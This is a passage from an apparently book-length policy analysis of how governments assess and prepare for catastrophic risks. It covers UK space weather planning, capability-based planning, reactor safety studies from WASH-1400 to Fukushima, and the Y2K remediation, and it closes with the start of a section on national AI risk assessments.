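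Even a report that few people read can be worth its cost if it gives outsiders something to check. GAO could criticise the index because FEMA had published its purpose and method. The 2022 act offers fewer such opportunities. Congress could improve it by setting a date for the annex and requiring a short update every two years on the dangers that change fastest. Geologists could then go a decade without revising the supervolcano chapter, while a small permanent staff kept the chapters on AI and engineered pandemics up to date.

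## How an assessment becomes preparation, or fails to

A small staff could keep an assessment up to date for decades without making anyone safer. Once officials have scored a risk, someone has to take charge of it, write a plan, find the money, rehearse the plan and correct the faults the rehearsal exposes. Britain's work on severe space weather is a good case to follow through these steps, because the danger has been on the National Risk Register since 2011 and the National Audit Office examined what officials did about it in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather*, published in March 2026.

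### What a severe solar storm could do

The Sun sometimes throws out huge clouds of charged material, or coronal mass ejections. When one disturbs Earth's magnetic field, it can send unexpected currents through long power lines and overheat transformers. Solar flares and fast-moving particles can also black out radio signals, disrupt satellites and cause errors in computer chips. The strongest storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, disrupted telegraphs and reportedly gave operators electric shocks. A storm of similar size missed Earth in July 2012. A smaller storm in March 1989 cut power to six million people in Canada for nine hours.

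The Met Office, Britain's weather service, writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. It describes one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, including at least one event about as strong as the Carrington event. Air travel would be disrupted for weeks. Some areas would lose power for up to a day, and places with damaged transformers could lose it for months. In 2022 the Met Office estimated the cost to Britain at about £9 billion.

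If the government is right that the chance of such a storm is 5 to 25 percent over five years, the expected loss is £90 million to £450 million a year. The £9 billion figure is very uncertain. For example, economists have estimated the cost of losing satellite navigation completely, but a storm would disrupt it on and off, and nobody knows what that would cost. Even so, preparations that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth £9 million to £45 million a year.

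How much anyone can do at the last minute depends on the type of space weather.

| What arrives | Typical warning |
|---|---|
| Solar flare | None, because its light and radio effects arrive together, as little as 8.5 minutes after leaving the Sun |
| Energetic particles | Minutes to hours |
| Coronal mass ejection | 18 to 96 hours for its arrival, but at most 30 minutes for a reliable estimate of its strength |

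Companies may therefore have to decide on expensive precautions before they know whether a storm will be severe. If shutting down some equipment costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage in a severe storm, the shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of a severe storm is above 5 percent (10/200). Half an hour is too short for a company and a ministry to agree on such a threshold, so they need to settle it in advance. The international warning scale is little help. A storm in May 2024 reached the top category but had only minor effects, though precautions around the world may have reduced them.

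### Who is in charge

Paddy McGuinness defended Britain's lead-department model in evidence published by the UK Parliament, arguing that departments hold the legal powers and oversee the agencies that do much of the work. A central resilience office would have to take over those powers or work through the departments anyway.

The model works less well for a danger that affects many sectors at once. Sian Jones, a director at the National Audit Office, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that whole-system leadership is often "quite patchy" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Even for flooding, a familiar danger, the environment department delegates to the Environment Agency, and local organisations carry out the response. Jones said things can be missed between these bodies.

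For space weather, the Cabinet Office divided the lead role among four bodies. The Met Office assesses the risk, and the science, energy and transport departments share the rest according to which sectors a storm affects. Until April 2025 the energy department coordinated their work, although nobody had formally made it the overall lead. It had the equivalent of half a full-time employee for this task. The National Audit Office found that some officials were confused about their own departments' responsibilities.

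The science department then took over, and the government made the transfer formal in December 2025. This was sensible because the department already oversees the Met Office and civil space policy. By January 2026 it had two specialists handling coordination. But the change interrupted the work. The steering group of officials from across government is supposed to meet every quarter, yet the auditors saw no evidence that it met between December 2024 and November 2025.

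One known effect is that particles from the Sun can damage the tiny components in computer chips. The energy department began looking in August 2023 for a team to assess this danger and plan for it, but neither it nor the science department had found a willing team by March 2026. The Cabinet Office can bring departments together, but it is not responsible for making them comply. It last updated its guidance on the lead department's role in 2004, and it promised a replacement by summer 2026.

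### Plans and money

The British government published a space weather strategy in 2021 with 12 commitments. The strategy did not set out how resilient the country should become, how much risk the government would accept or what the work would cost. NASA's auditors could measure the asteroid search against a legal target of 90 percent, but British auditors had no such target for space weather. Britain's energy department stopped formally tracking the commitments in August 2023.

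That year the science department asked for summaries of the response plans for 14 sectors and received six. Only one, for aviation, described any planning specifically for space weather. The other five described general emergency plans or plans for power cuts. In 2024 the department asked for the full plans, with guidance on how to adapt them, and again received few. Departments said they had other priorities, too few resources or no way of working with the sector concerned. The science department made a new request in February 2026.

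Solar storms and ordinary storms can both cut off power and stop trains, but forecasters can see an ordinary storm coming earlier and say which regions it will probably hit. A general plan may still be good enough for a solar storm, but someone has to check. The auditors found no evidence that departments relying on general plans had tested this.

The British government doesn't know how much it spends on space weather, and departments get no extra money for leading on a risk. Much of the spending that the auditors could identify goes to forecasting. The Met Office's round-the-clock space weather centre had a budget of £6.7 million in 2025–26, which will rise to an average of £11.2 million a year until 2030. Britain has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite due for launch in 2031 that should give better estimates of when a storm will arrive. Forecasters in other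 countries respect the British centre and use its services. But a forecast is useful only to people who know how to respond, and as far as the government knows, only the electricity and aviation sectors have specific procedures to reduce the damage. Defence officials say they have some too, but the auditors did not check this.

The electricity industry shows that the whole sequence can work. Since 2003 National Grid has required new transformers to withstand the currents that solar storms cause. The Met Office produces a special forecast for the industry. The industry also wrote a plan with the government in 2025 and rehearsed it. Grid operators intend to increase the monitors on their network from four to more than 100. The industry probably did better than others because its companies own the equipment at risk and regulation encourages them to protect it. In telecommunications, by contrast,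 the science department has calculated the cost of greater resilience but has found no workable way to pay for it.

The Cabinet Office has made one useful change to how risk assessments affect spending. In the 2025 Spending Review, it asked departments for the first time which of their bids would make the country more resilient to risks in the NSRA, and advised the Treasury on which to favour. Space weather was a large part of the case for five packages. The science department said all five received funding, but nobody has yet compared them with what the country needs.

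### Exercises and corrections

The energy department ran three discussion exercises on space weather in 2024. The auditors thought the exercises were good, and they exposed gaps. In July, participants learned that nobody had arranged to tell local resilience forums about a severe storm. These forums bring together the police, other emergency services and councils in each area, and would coordinate the local response. Departments had also not considered whether they would have enough staff during a storm to carry out their own plans.

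The department had intended to move on to full simulations with industry and then international exercises every two years. In December 2024 officials put these on hold because too many response plans were missing. Waiting for the plans makes some sense, but an exercise can also push people to write them. The National Audit Office wants a simulation with local responders within three years. Australia and the United States have recently held exercises of this kind.

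Britain is unlikely to hold one of its largest exercises on space weather soon. The Cabinet Office oversees only one a year and has given priority to dangers with a higher impact score, such as a pandemic and a national power failure. That is reasonable, and some of these exercises should rehearse effects that a solar storm would also cause.

Real solar storms have tested parts of the system. Officials judged that their arrangements worked well in May 2024, and the auditors found that forecasters and the science department cooperated effectively during another storm in November 2025. Both storms were too mild to force a choice between costly precautions and serious damage. Under the government's framework, the science department should ask for the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, COBR, if it can no longer coordinate the response itself. The auditors think it would probably ask only after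 the storm had caused damage, or too late for precautions such as closing British airspace.

Officials still have to fix the problems they find. They have not carried out all the recommendations from the 2024 exercises, and their predecessors did not fully act on the lessons of the pandemic exercises. The Met Office has run at least 12 exercises and 17 workshops for other organisations since the start of 2022, but nobody collects the lessons systematically.

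The United States has had the same problem with real disasters. An agency responding to a new disaster has little time to review earlier ones, and GAO found that FEMA had completed reviews of only 29 percent of the disasters from 2017 to 2019. GAO also found that FEMA had no formal way to track whether anyone corrected the faults those reviews identified.

### Lists of what a country must be able to do

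A government can list the functions that many dangers require, such as treating mass casualties or restoring communications, instead of writing a plan for every danger. Planners call this capability-based planning. They still begin with scenarios to work out what the country must be able to do, but they don't need to rank the scenarios by likelihood.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built the best-known list, the Target Capabilities List, after the attacks of 2001. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes the method. White House officials wrote 15 planning scenarios. DHS listed everything that people would have to do in each one and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600 tasks. With state and local officials, it picked out about 300 that were critical, mostly because they would save lives or prevent serious damage, and grouped these into 36 capabilities. The influenza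 scenario, for example, produced the task of providing immunisations, which belongs to a capability for getting preventive treatment to a whole population in time. *DHS Releases National Preparedness Guidelines* (2007) announced the final list. Von Winterfeldt and Mayank's *A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities* puts its total at 37 capabilities.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. State and local officials questioned whether the set was balanced and plausible. DHS replied that the scenarios were meant to cover the full range of functions, not to predict events. The White House had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because responders already knew how to handle them.

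Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this choice skewed the list towards terrorism. GAO's analysis suggests that the effect was modest. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to both terrorism and natural or accidental disasters, and that the biggest difference was in prevention, which is possible for terrorist attacks but not for hurricanes. Funding was more skewed than the list. DHS gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism, though many of them looked for equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies. But Congress and the president had told DHS to emphasise terrorism, so a better set of scenarios might not have changed the spending much.

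Besides listing functions, planners have to decide how much of each one a place needs. DHS planned to set different levels for groups of places according to population and other risk factors. In 2005 it still had no basic standards for comparing one fire service or police force with another, so GAO struggled to judge what the grants had achieved.

FEMA now requires communities in some grant programmes to complete two assessments of the dangers they face, one of which identifies the threats that would most strain their capabilities. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024) found that the work was a significant burden and that some communities made limited use of the results. FEMA first assessed the federal government's own capabilities in 2022, according to GAO.

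Britain's equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment. Officials compare the country's preparedness with the planning assumptions drawn from the NSRA, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, the government also set up a "red team" to look for weaknesses in the assessment as an opponent would.

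This could reveal problems that a risk score doesn't show. A minister can't tell from a likelihood score of 4 for space weather whether the country could cope, but a poor rating for emergency communications would identify a specific weakness to fix. However, the assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" without saying what they are, so outsiders can't check its progress. A capability can also get a good rating and still be too small for a catastrophe that the NSRA leaves out.

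Officials have been assessing local resilience forums in a similar way since September 2024. Their assessments have covered telecommunications, transport, and gas and electricity, all of which a solar storm could disrupt. The Cabinet Office is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine the plans for the most severe national crises, and it held a trial in December 2025.

### Plans that mainly reassure

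In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some plans fail because they are "fantasy documents", which promise more than any organisation can deliver and serve mainly to reassure people.

Clarke began to develop the idea in Alaska after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, as he recalls in the University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*. The oil industry had said it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In one set of figures, planners expected to recover 62.5 percent of 4,000 barrels, with skimmers collecting 1,000 barrels from the water and crews recovering 1,500 from the shore. Clarke would call 20 percent a success, and he says that no response to a spill in open water has ever achieved it. The planners had applied assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water to a huge spill.

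In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes the same mistake in other fields. Electricity companies know how to deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their storm plans. The US Postal Service had a plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. According to Clarke, such plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protesters and the press, not only from cynical executives. All the parties to these conflicts want evidence that someone has the danger under control.

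The space weather case only partly fits, because the auditors describe neglect and confusion more than fantasy. British officials made few extravagant promises. The boldest was probably the 2021 strategy's aim that departments, industry and local forums would link their plans to space weather by 2026. The energy department recorded how few plans it received, and officials stopped the exercises because the plans weren't ready. People who wanted a document mainly for show would have had little reason to do either.

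Clarke's point about borrowed assumptions fits much better. Five of the six departmental returns in 2023 relied on general plans or plans for power cuts, and nobody seems to have asked whether a solar storm was similar enough to the events those plans covered. Officials could make the same mistake if they took their success in the mild storm of May 2024 as evidence that they could handle a severe one.

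Guillén pointed out that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents are useless or make disasters more likely by making people less vigilant. Britain's space weather plans are hard to judge on this point because no severe storm has hit the country since the government began planning. Clarke also accepts that realistic plans have reduced the harm from some disasters, so his argument is a reason to test plans rather than stop writing them.

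In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), the political scientist Thomas Birkland applies the idea to the aftermath of disasters, arguing that reports on lessons learned often exist to prove that someone in authority has done something. A public record of the corrections that officials have completed would make such reports harder to pass off as progress.

### The case for general readiness

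Many planners think that assessing each danger separately matters less than being ready for anything. The House of Lords committee that reviewed the NSRA in 2021 wanted the government to move from forecasting individual risks towards "generalised resilience". Eleanor Parker, who runs training at the UK Resilience Academy, told the committee's successor in 2026 that planners should work out what people will need as a result of an emergency and build the capabilities to meet those needs. She thought this would prepare them better than concentrating on a particular danger such as pandemic influenza.

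The argument has a lot in its favour. The next catastrophe may not be on anyone's list, and GAO's figure of 30 shared capabilities out of 36 suggests that most of the work would be useful whichever catastrophe came. Officials also practise general skills regularly in floods and fires, whereas they might go a whole career without using a plan for solar storms. The British government prefers general plans, with special ones only for dangers with unusual or extreme effects. The National Audit Office accepts that general plans would probably deal with some of the effects of space weather.

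General readiness helps much less before an emergency than during one. Shutting down a vulnerable transformer or closing airspace in time requires specific knowledge of solar storms, as does building a transformer that can survive one. Sharing resources is another weak point. DHS let communities count help from their neighbours towards their capabilities, which works for a tornado but not for a disaster in which the neighbours need the same help. Planners also need scenarios to judge how bad an emergency could be before they can decide how many generators or hospital beds to buy.

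General planning and planning for specific risks therefore depend on each other. The auditors would expect a department to start with its general plan, check whether it would work in a solar storm, fill any gaps and send the result to the lead department. This is much less work than writing a new plan for every risk, but most departments had not done it.

### The Lords' report of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience*, after a nine-month inquiry. The committee called British planning "out of date, underfunded and untested", according to The National. It thought the country might be ready for mass flooding or fuel shortages, but not for several emergencies at once or for one that set off others. Its chair, Baroness Coussins, gave the example of a cyber attack that leads to a power cut, then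 to a transport shutdown and empty shops.

The committee also found that fragmented leadership was preventing plans from being put into practice, as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reported. This agrees with the auditors' findings on space weather, though the committee judged the whole system and the auditors examined only one risk in detail.

According to Raj (2026), in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, the committee wants a cabinet minister who deals only with resilience, supported by a senior official, and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. It would also give local resilience forums legal status and steady funding, and require public and private organisations to hold regular stress tests. LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats* adds that the committee wants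 the minister in place within six months, because the present arrangements lack "seniority". The committee set the same deadline for a national resilience strategy.

The government has neither accepted nor rejected the proposals. London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that it would "carefully review" them. The government also pointed to its Be Ready campaign, which encourages households to keep emergency supplies, and to Albiston Shadow, a large home defence exercise planned for 2027. It cited more than £1 billion for pandemic security too, according to London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*. These are real preparations, but they don't answer the complaint about leadership. Albiston Shadow will simulate hostile attacks, so it may rehearse power and communications failures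 without testing the decisions that come before a solar storm.

A dedicated minister could have ordered a department to take responsibility for damaged computer chips, if the prime minister backed the order. But the minister would still depend on other departments for legal powers and expertise, as McGuinness's defence of the present system implies. A legal duty to hold stress tests would have made it harder to pause the space weather exercises, though organisations could satisfy it with easy tests. The annual statement would cost the least, and would be more useful if the prime minister had to report how many departments had sent in their plans.

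## Reactor accidents and the year 2000 bug: technology assessed before a disaster

Governments sometimes assess a technological threat before it has caused a disaster. The United States government estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown before any commercial reactor of the kind it studied had melted its fuel. It also spent years preparing for a computer fault that would do most of its damage after 31 December 1999.

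### Why officials wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator. In 1957 a study for Congress, WASH-740, described an accident in which a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and both its emergency cooling and its containment building failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, such an accident could have killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion of damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance at around one in a million per reactor each year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number, according to *WASH-1400*, a history written for the NRC (Bartel, 2016).

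Without usable probabilities, engineers designed plants to survive a list of "credible" accidents, which included a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike. They judged which accidents were likely enough to list without putting figures on the likelihood.

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor accident failed. In 1953 General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, considered how to estimate it by combining the chances of each small malfunction in a chain. Its engineers lacked the statistical knowledge and its statisticians didn't know the reactors, and by 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded. A contractor then gave the AEC estimates for a catastrophic accident that ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 million billion years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC had wanted the estimates to put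 a 1965 update of WASH-740 in context, because the consequences of an accident had become worse as reactors grew larger. It didn't believe the estimates, and it left the update unpublished.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), AEC officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. No disaster had prompted the study, but public relations motivated it at least as much as foresight did.

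### How to estimate an accident that has never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that are already familiar. Pumps and valves fail fairly often, in reactors and elsewhere, so engineers can measure their failure rates and combine them.

Analysts start with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power. They then draw an event tree, as Battelle did for bioterrorism, with a split wherever a safety system works or fails. Most branches end with a safe reactor and a few end with a damaged core. To find the chance that a safety system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, working backwards from the failure to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. If any one of several faults could cause the failure by itself, they add the chances, which is accurate when the chances are small.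 If several faults must occur together, they multiply the chances, but only if the faults are independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every ten years. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay, so it needs cooling. It has two backup pumps, either of which can do the job. Each pump has a 0.6 percent chance of a motor failure and a 0.4 percent chance of a stuck valve, so it fails about 1 percent of the time. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Even then, the operators have a 90 percent chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is

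0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Now suppose that the same crew maintains both pumps, and that one pump failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning a single mistake that disables both. The chance of losing both pumps becomes 0.001 for the shared mistake plus 0.009 × 0.009 for separate failures, or about 0.00108. This makes core damage almost eleven times as likely. The next table shows the effect of adding a third pump maintained by the same crew.

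| Backup pumps | Yearly chance if all failures are independent | Yearly chance if one failure in ten disables every pump |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 93,000 |
| Three | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

If the pumps fail independently, the third pump makes the plant 100 times safer against this accident. When the shared mistake is included, the third pump reduces the risk by only about 7 percent, and the owner would do better to have different crews maintain the pumps. The AEC blamed the absurdly low estimates it received in the 1960s on the neglect of such common causes.

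Analysts repeat the calculation for other initiating events and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of damaged cores per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

| Initiating event | How often | Chance of core damage if it happens | Damaged cores per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | Once in 10 years | 0.011% | 11 |
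| Small leak of cooling water | Once in 250 years | 0.4% | 16 |
| Large pipe break | Once in 10,000 years | 2% | 2 |
| Total | | | 29 |

The core damage frequency is 29 per million reactor-years, or about 1 in 35,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 such reactors would average one damaged core about every 350 years. A full assessment then estimates how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would reach.

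### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the new study. About 60 people worked on it for three years, using methods that the Defense Department and NASA had developed, and it cost about $4 million. The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is usually known by its number, WASH-1400.

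Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. This was higher than people had expected, but the team also thought most core melts would do much less harm than people feared, with the most likely number of deaths being less than one. It estimated a 1 in a million chance each year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would soon kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

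The executive summary also said it was unlikely that the team had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Experience could hardly test this, because commercial reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel. The chance of that record was 99 percent if the true risk of a melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 82 percent if the risk was 1 in 1,000.

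### The Lewis review

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, told the agency that many people thought Rasmussen's report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but said that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed that its probabilities were right to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought that margin was too small, but they couldn't offer a better figure or say whether the estimates were too high or too low.

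An industry-sponsored reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, was more confident about the direction of the error. It argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but also that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13.

Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely, but many other reactors didn't have it. The data on human error were also limited.

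In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama exposed another weakness. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and after five and a half hours the last four working relief valves failed. Rasmussen's team treated this failure as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that it could have happened sooner, when the reactor was in more danger. In fact, the valves had stopped because they had used up their compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

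The reviewers' most fundamental criticism, which applies to every assessment of this kind, was that nobody can list all possible accidents. Analysts can only try to show that the ones they left out add little to the risk. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show this with much confidence for a machine as complex as a reactor.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, as its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It still wanted its staff to use the method more, especially to compare designs and identify which accident sequences mattered most. This distinction was sensible because an error that affects every sequence equally would make the total wrong without changing the ranking.

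### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of faulty maintenance. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. As cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps the reactor needed.

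The Three Mile Island accident confirmed one of the most useful results in WASH-1400, that small leaks posed a greater risk than the large pipe breaks engineers had concentrated on before the study. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this result. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and the public received no significant dose of radiation from the accident.

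But the team had not foreseen that operators would misread their instruments and turn off the pumps. It could not have predicted the exact sequence, because it had studied a different reactor design, but the omission still supports the reviewers' doubts about human error.

The accident also casts some doubt on the estimate of 1 in 20,000. Lewis and colleagues had counted several hundred reactor-years of relevant experience. If the total was 500 by the time of the accident, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5 percent at Rasmussen's central estimate and 12 percent at the top of his range. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it makes a higher rate more plausible, at least for reactors of the time.

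### From one study to a routine

American officials had assessed the danger in WASH-1400 before a major reactor accident, which, according to the NRC, revived the study. The accident did much to make officials use the results, which partly supports the idea that governments react only to disasters. Afterwards, researchers began new studies of earthquakes, fires and human error.

Even then, the changes took years. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all mains and backup power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1990 the agency published a new study of five plants, based on 15 more years of data. Bartel reports that the results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but showed the plants to be safer. The NRC had also learned from the criticism of its first study, and in June 1989 it formed a special committee to review a draft of the new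 one.

In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, alongside its older design rules. Three years later, it published guidance on how plant owners could use the method to support changes to their licences. Analysts can also use the method to judge a newly discovered fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump that turns out to have been broken for six months. Analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and calculate how much the fault increased the risk. In the invented plant above, a broken pump would have made the power-loss accident about nine times as likely until it was fixed. Analysts can therefore measure how serious a near miss was, even if nobody at the plant was alarmed by it.

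### The causes that analysts leave out

After an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the Fukushima plant followed its emergency procedures and still had backup power to cool the reactors. Then an unusually large tsunami disabled the backup power and other vital systems, and three cores melted.

Three reactors that each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year would all melt down in the same year only once in 8 trillion years. But the tsunami was a common cause of failure in all three. An analyst who studied each reactor separately and multiplied the probabilities would have missed the danger almost entirely.

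Engineers had known about this kind of cause for decades. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues listed floods and tsunamis, along with fires and earthquakes, among the events that could disable several safety systems at once. They also doubted WASH-1400's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added very little to the risk. Leaving out a cause can only make a risk estimate too low, whereas an error in a pump's failure rate can make it too high or too low. The reviewers therefore wanted plants to have direct defences against each of these events, so that safety would not depend on calculating their effects correctly.

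### A fault with a known date

For decades, programmers had saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so computers couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900, as GAO explained. A pension program might subtract 35 from 99 and correctly find that someone born in 1935 turned 64 in 1999. In 2000, it would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35.

People knew when the year 2000 bug would strike but not how much harm it would do. A special Senate committee had held ten hearings by February 1999, but its leaders wrote in the covering letter to its first report that they still could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist.

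GAO put the year 2000 bug on its list of high-risk problems in February 1997. Willemssen, in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, told a House subcommittee that GAO did so because of how widely the bug could disrupt government operations. By July, 24 federal agencies had submitted progress reports, and GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) warned that they needed to move faster. GAO eventually produced more than 160 reports and testimonies on the subject.

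President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998. It set up more than 25 working groups for different sectors, while the White House budget office named a lead agency for each of 43 important programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare (Willemssen, 2000, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*). The council's chair, John Koskinen, had direct access to the president's staff as an assistant to the president. For the New Year weekend, the government opened a centre that collected reports from agencies, states, companies and foreign countries.

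Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half the delegates didn't know why they were there. More than 170 took part in the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun serious work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded, helped them share information.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending on the bug at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Nobody had agreed on how to count the spending, and some of it went on new systems that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

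Hundreds of computers did fail after midnight. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. But technicians fixed most of the faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

### Did the work prevent a disaster?

Koskinen said in a USINFO interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor. The Senate committee also thought the spending was necessary. Both had spent about two years urging people to act, so they were unlikely to conclude that the effort had been wasted.

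The best evidence against them is that Italy, Spain and Russia had no disaster either, though most analysts agreed that they had spent less per person than the United States. The committee admitted it was somewhat surprised by how little went wrong abroad.

It offered several explanations. Those countries relied less on computers, and their systems were less interconnected. Countries that started late could use American software tools and learn from other people's mistakes. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign operations and pressed their host countries to prepare. Some organisations turned their computers' clocks back, while others put extra staff on duty or worked by hand.

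Some failures also went unreported. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad kept quiet about their problems out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Britain and Germany were among 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some.

Only some of these explanations support the American approach. If late starters succeeded because they borrowed American tools, the early spending did more good than it seemed to. But if setting computer clocks back or having staff on standby was often enough, some American organisations could probably have achieved the same result for much less money.

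Forecasts about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, were badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Earlier tests on a good sample might have saved a lot of unnecessary work.

The year 2000 bug was real. It caused faults even after years of repairs, and large payment systems plainly needed fixing. Spending $100 billion would have been worthwhile on average if it removed a 10 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, but this compares the whole effort with doing nothing. Much of the final spending may have prevented very little. Nobody can measure how much it prevented, because no comparable group of organisations left their systems unrepaired.

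### What made early assessment possible

American nuclear power plants need a licence to operate, so the regulator can demand safety analysis before a plant opens and changes afterwards. Companies could run payroll programs without a licence, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought Washington had too little time to regulate the repairs, except in industries it already regulated closely, such as finance. In 1997, according to the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, Bennett and another senator asked six financial regulators how ready they and the companies they supervised were. The answers worried Bennett enough that he held hearings.

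In both cases, people could divide the danger into parts they understood. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. In 10,000 trials, each part would fail about 100 times, but the accident would have only a 1 percent chance of happening. Engineers can therefore learn a great deal about the parts before an accident happens. With the year 2000 bug, programmers could search for dates in existing code and test the repairs by setting a clock forward. Many organisations could estimate the cost of repairs at about a dollar per line of code.

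The year 2000 bug also had a known date, which made delay hard to defend. Reactor accidents have no such deadline, and the AEC took 15 years after WASH-740 to start a study that could estimate their probability. The date also meant the Senate knew when to stop, and it closed its special committee on 29 February 2000, the leap day that some computers might have missed.

Finally, assessors need data from the people who own the technology. The NRC could get it from its licence holders, and the White House could require progress reports from federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules applied to their disclosures about the bug. It also took action against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready. Congress encouraged other firms to share information by limiting their liability for statements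 made in good faith. But Willemssen noted that the government couldn't make private companies report every failure. If it could have, there would now be better evidence of how much of the $100 billion was necessary.

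## How governments assess the risks of AI today

Governments have begun to assess the dangers of AI, even though it has no fixed deadline like the year 2000 bug and few of them license it the way they license reactors. By December 2026, officials in Britain, the United States and China had all covered AI in national assessments or emergency plans. Most of what they have published concerns people misusing AI or countries competing over it, with much less about loss of control.

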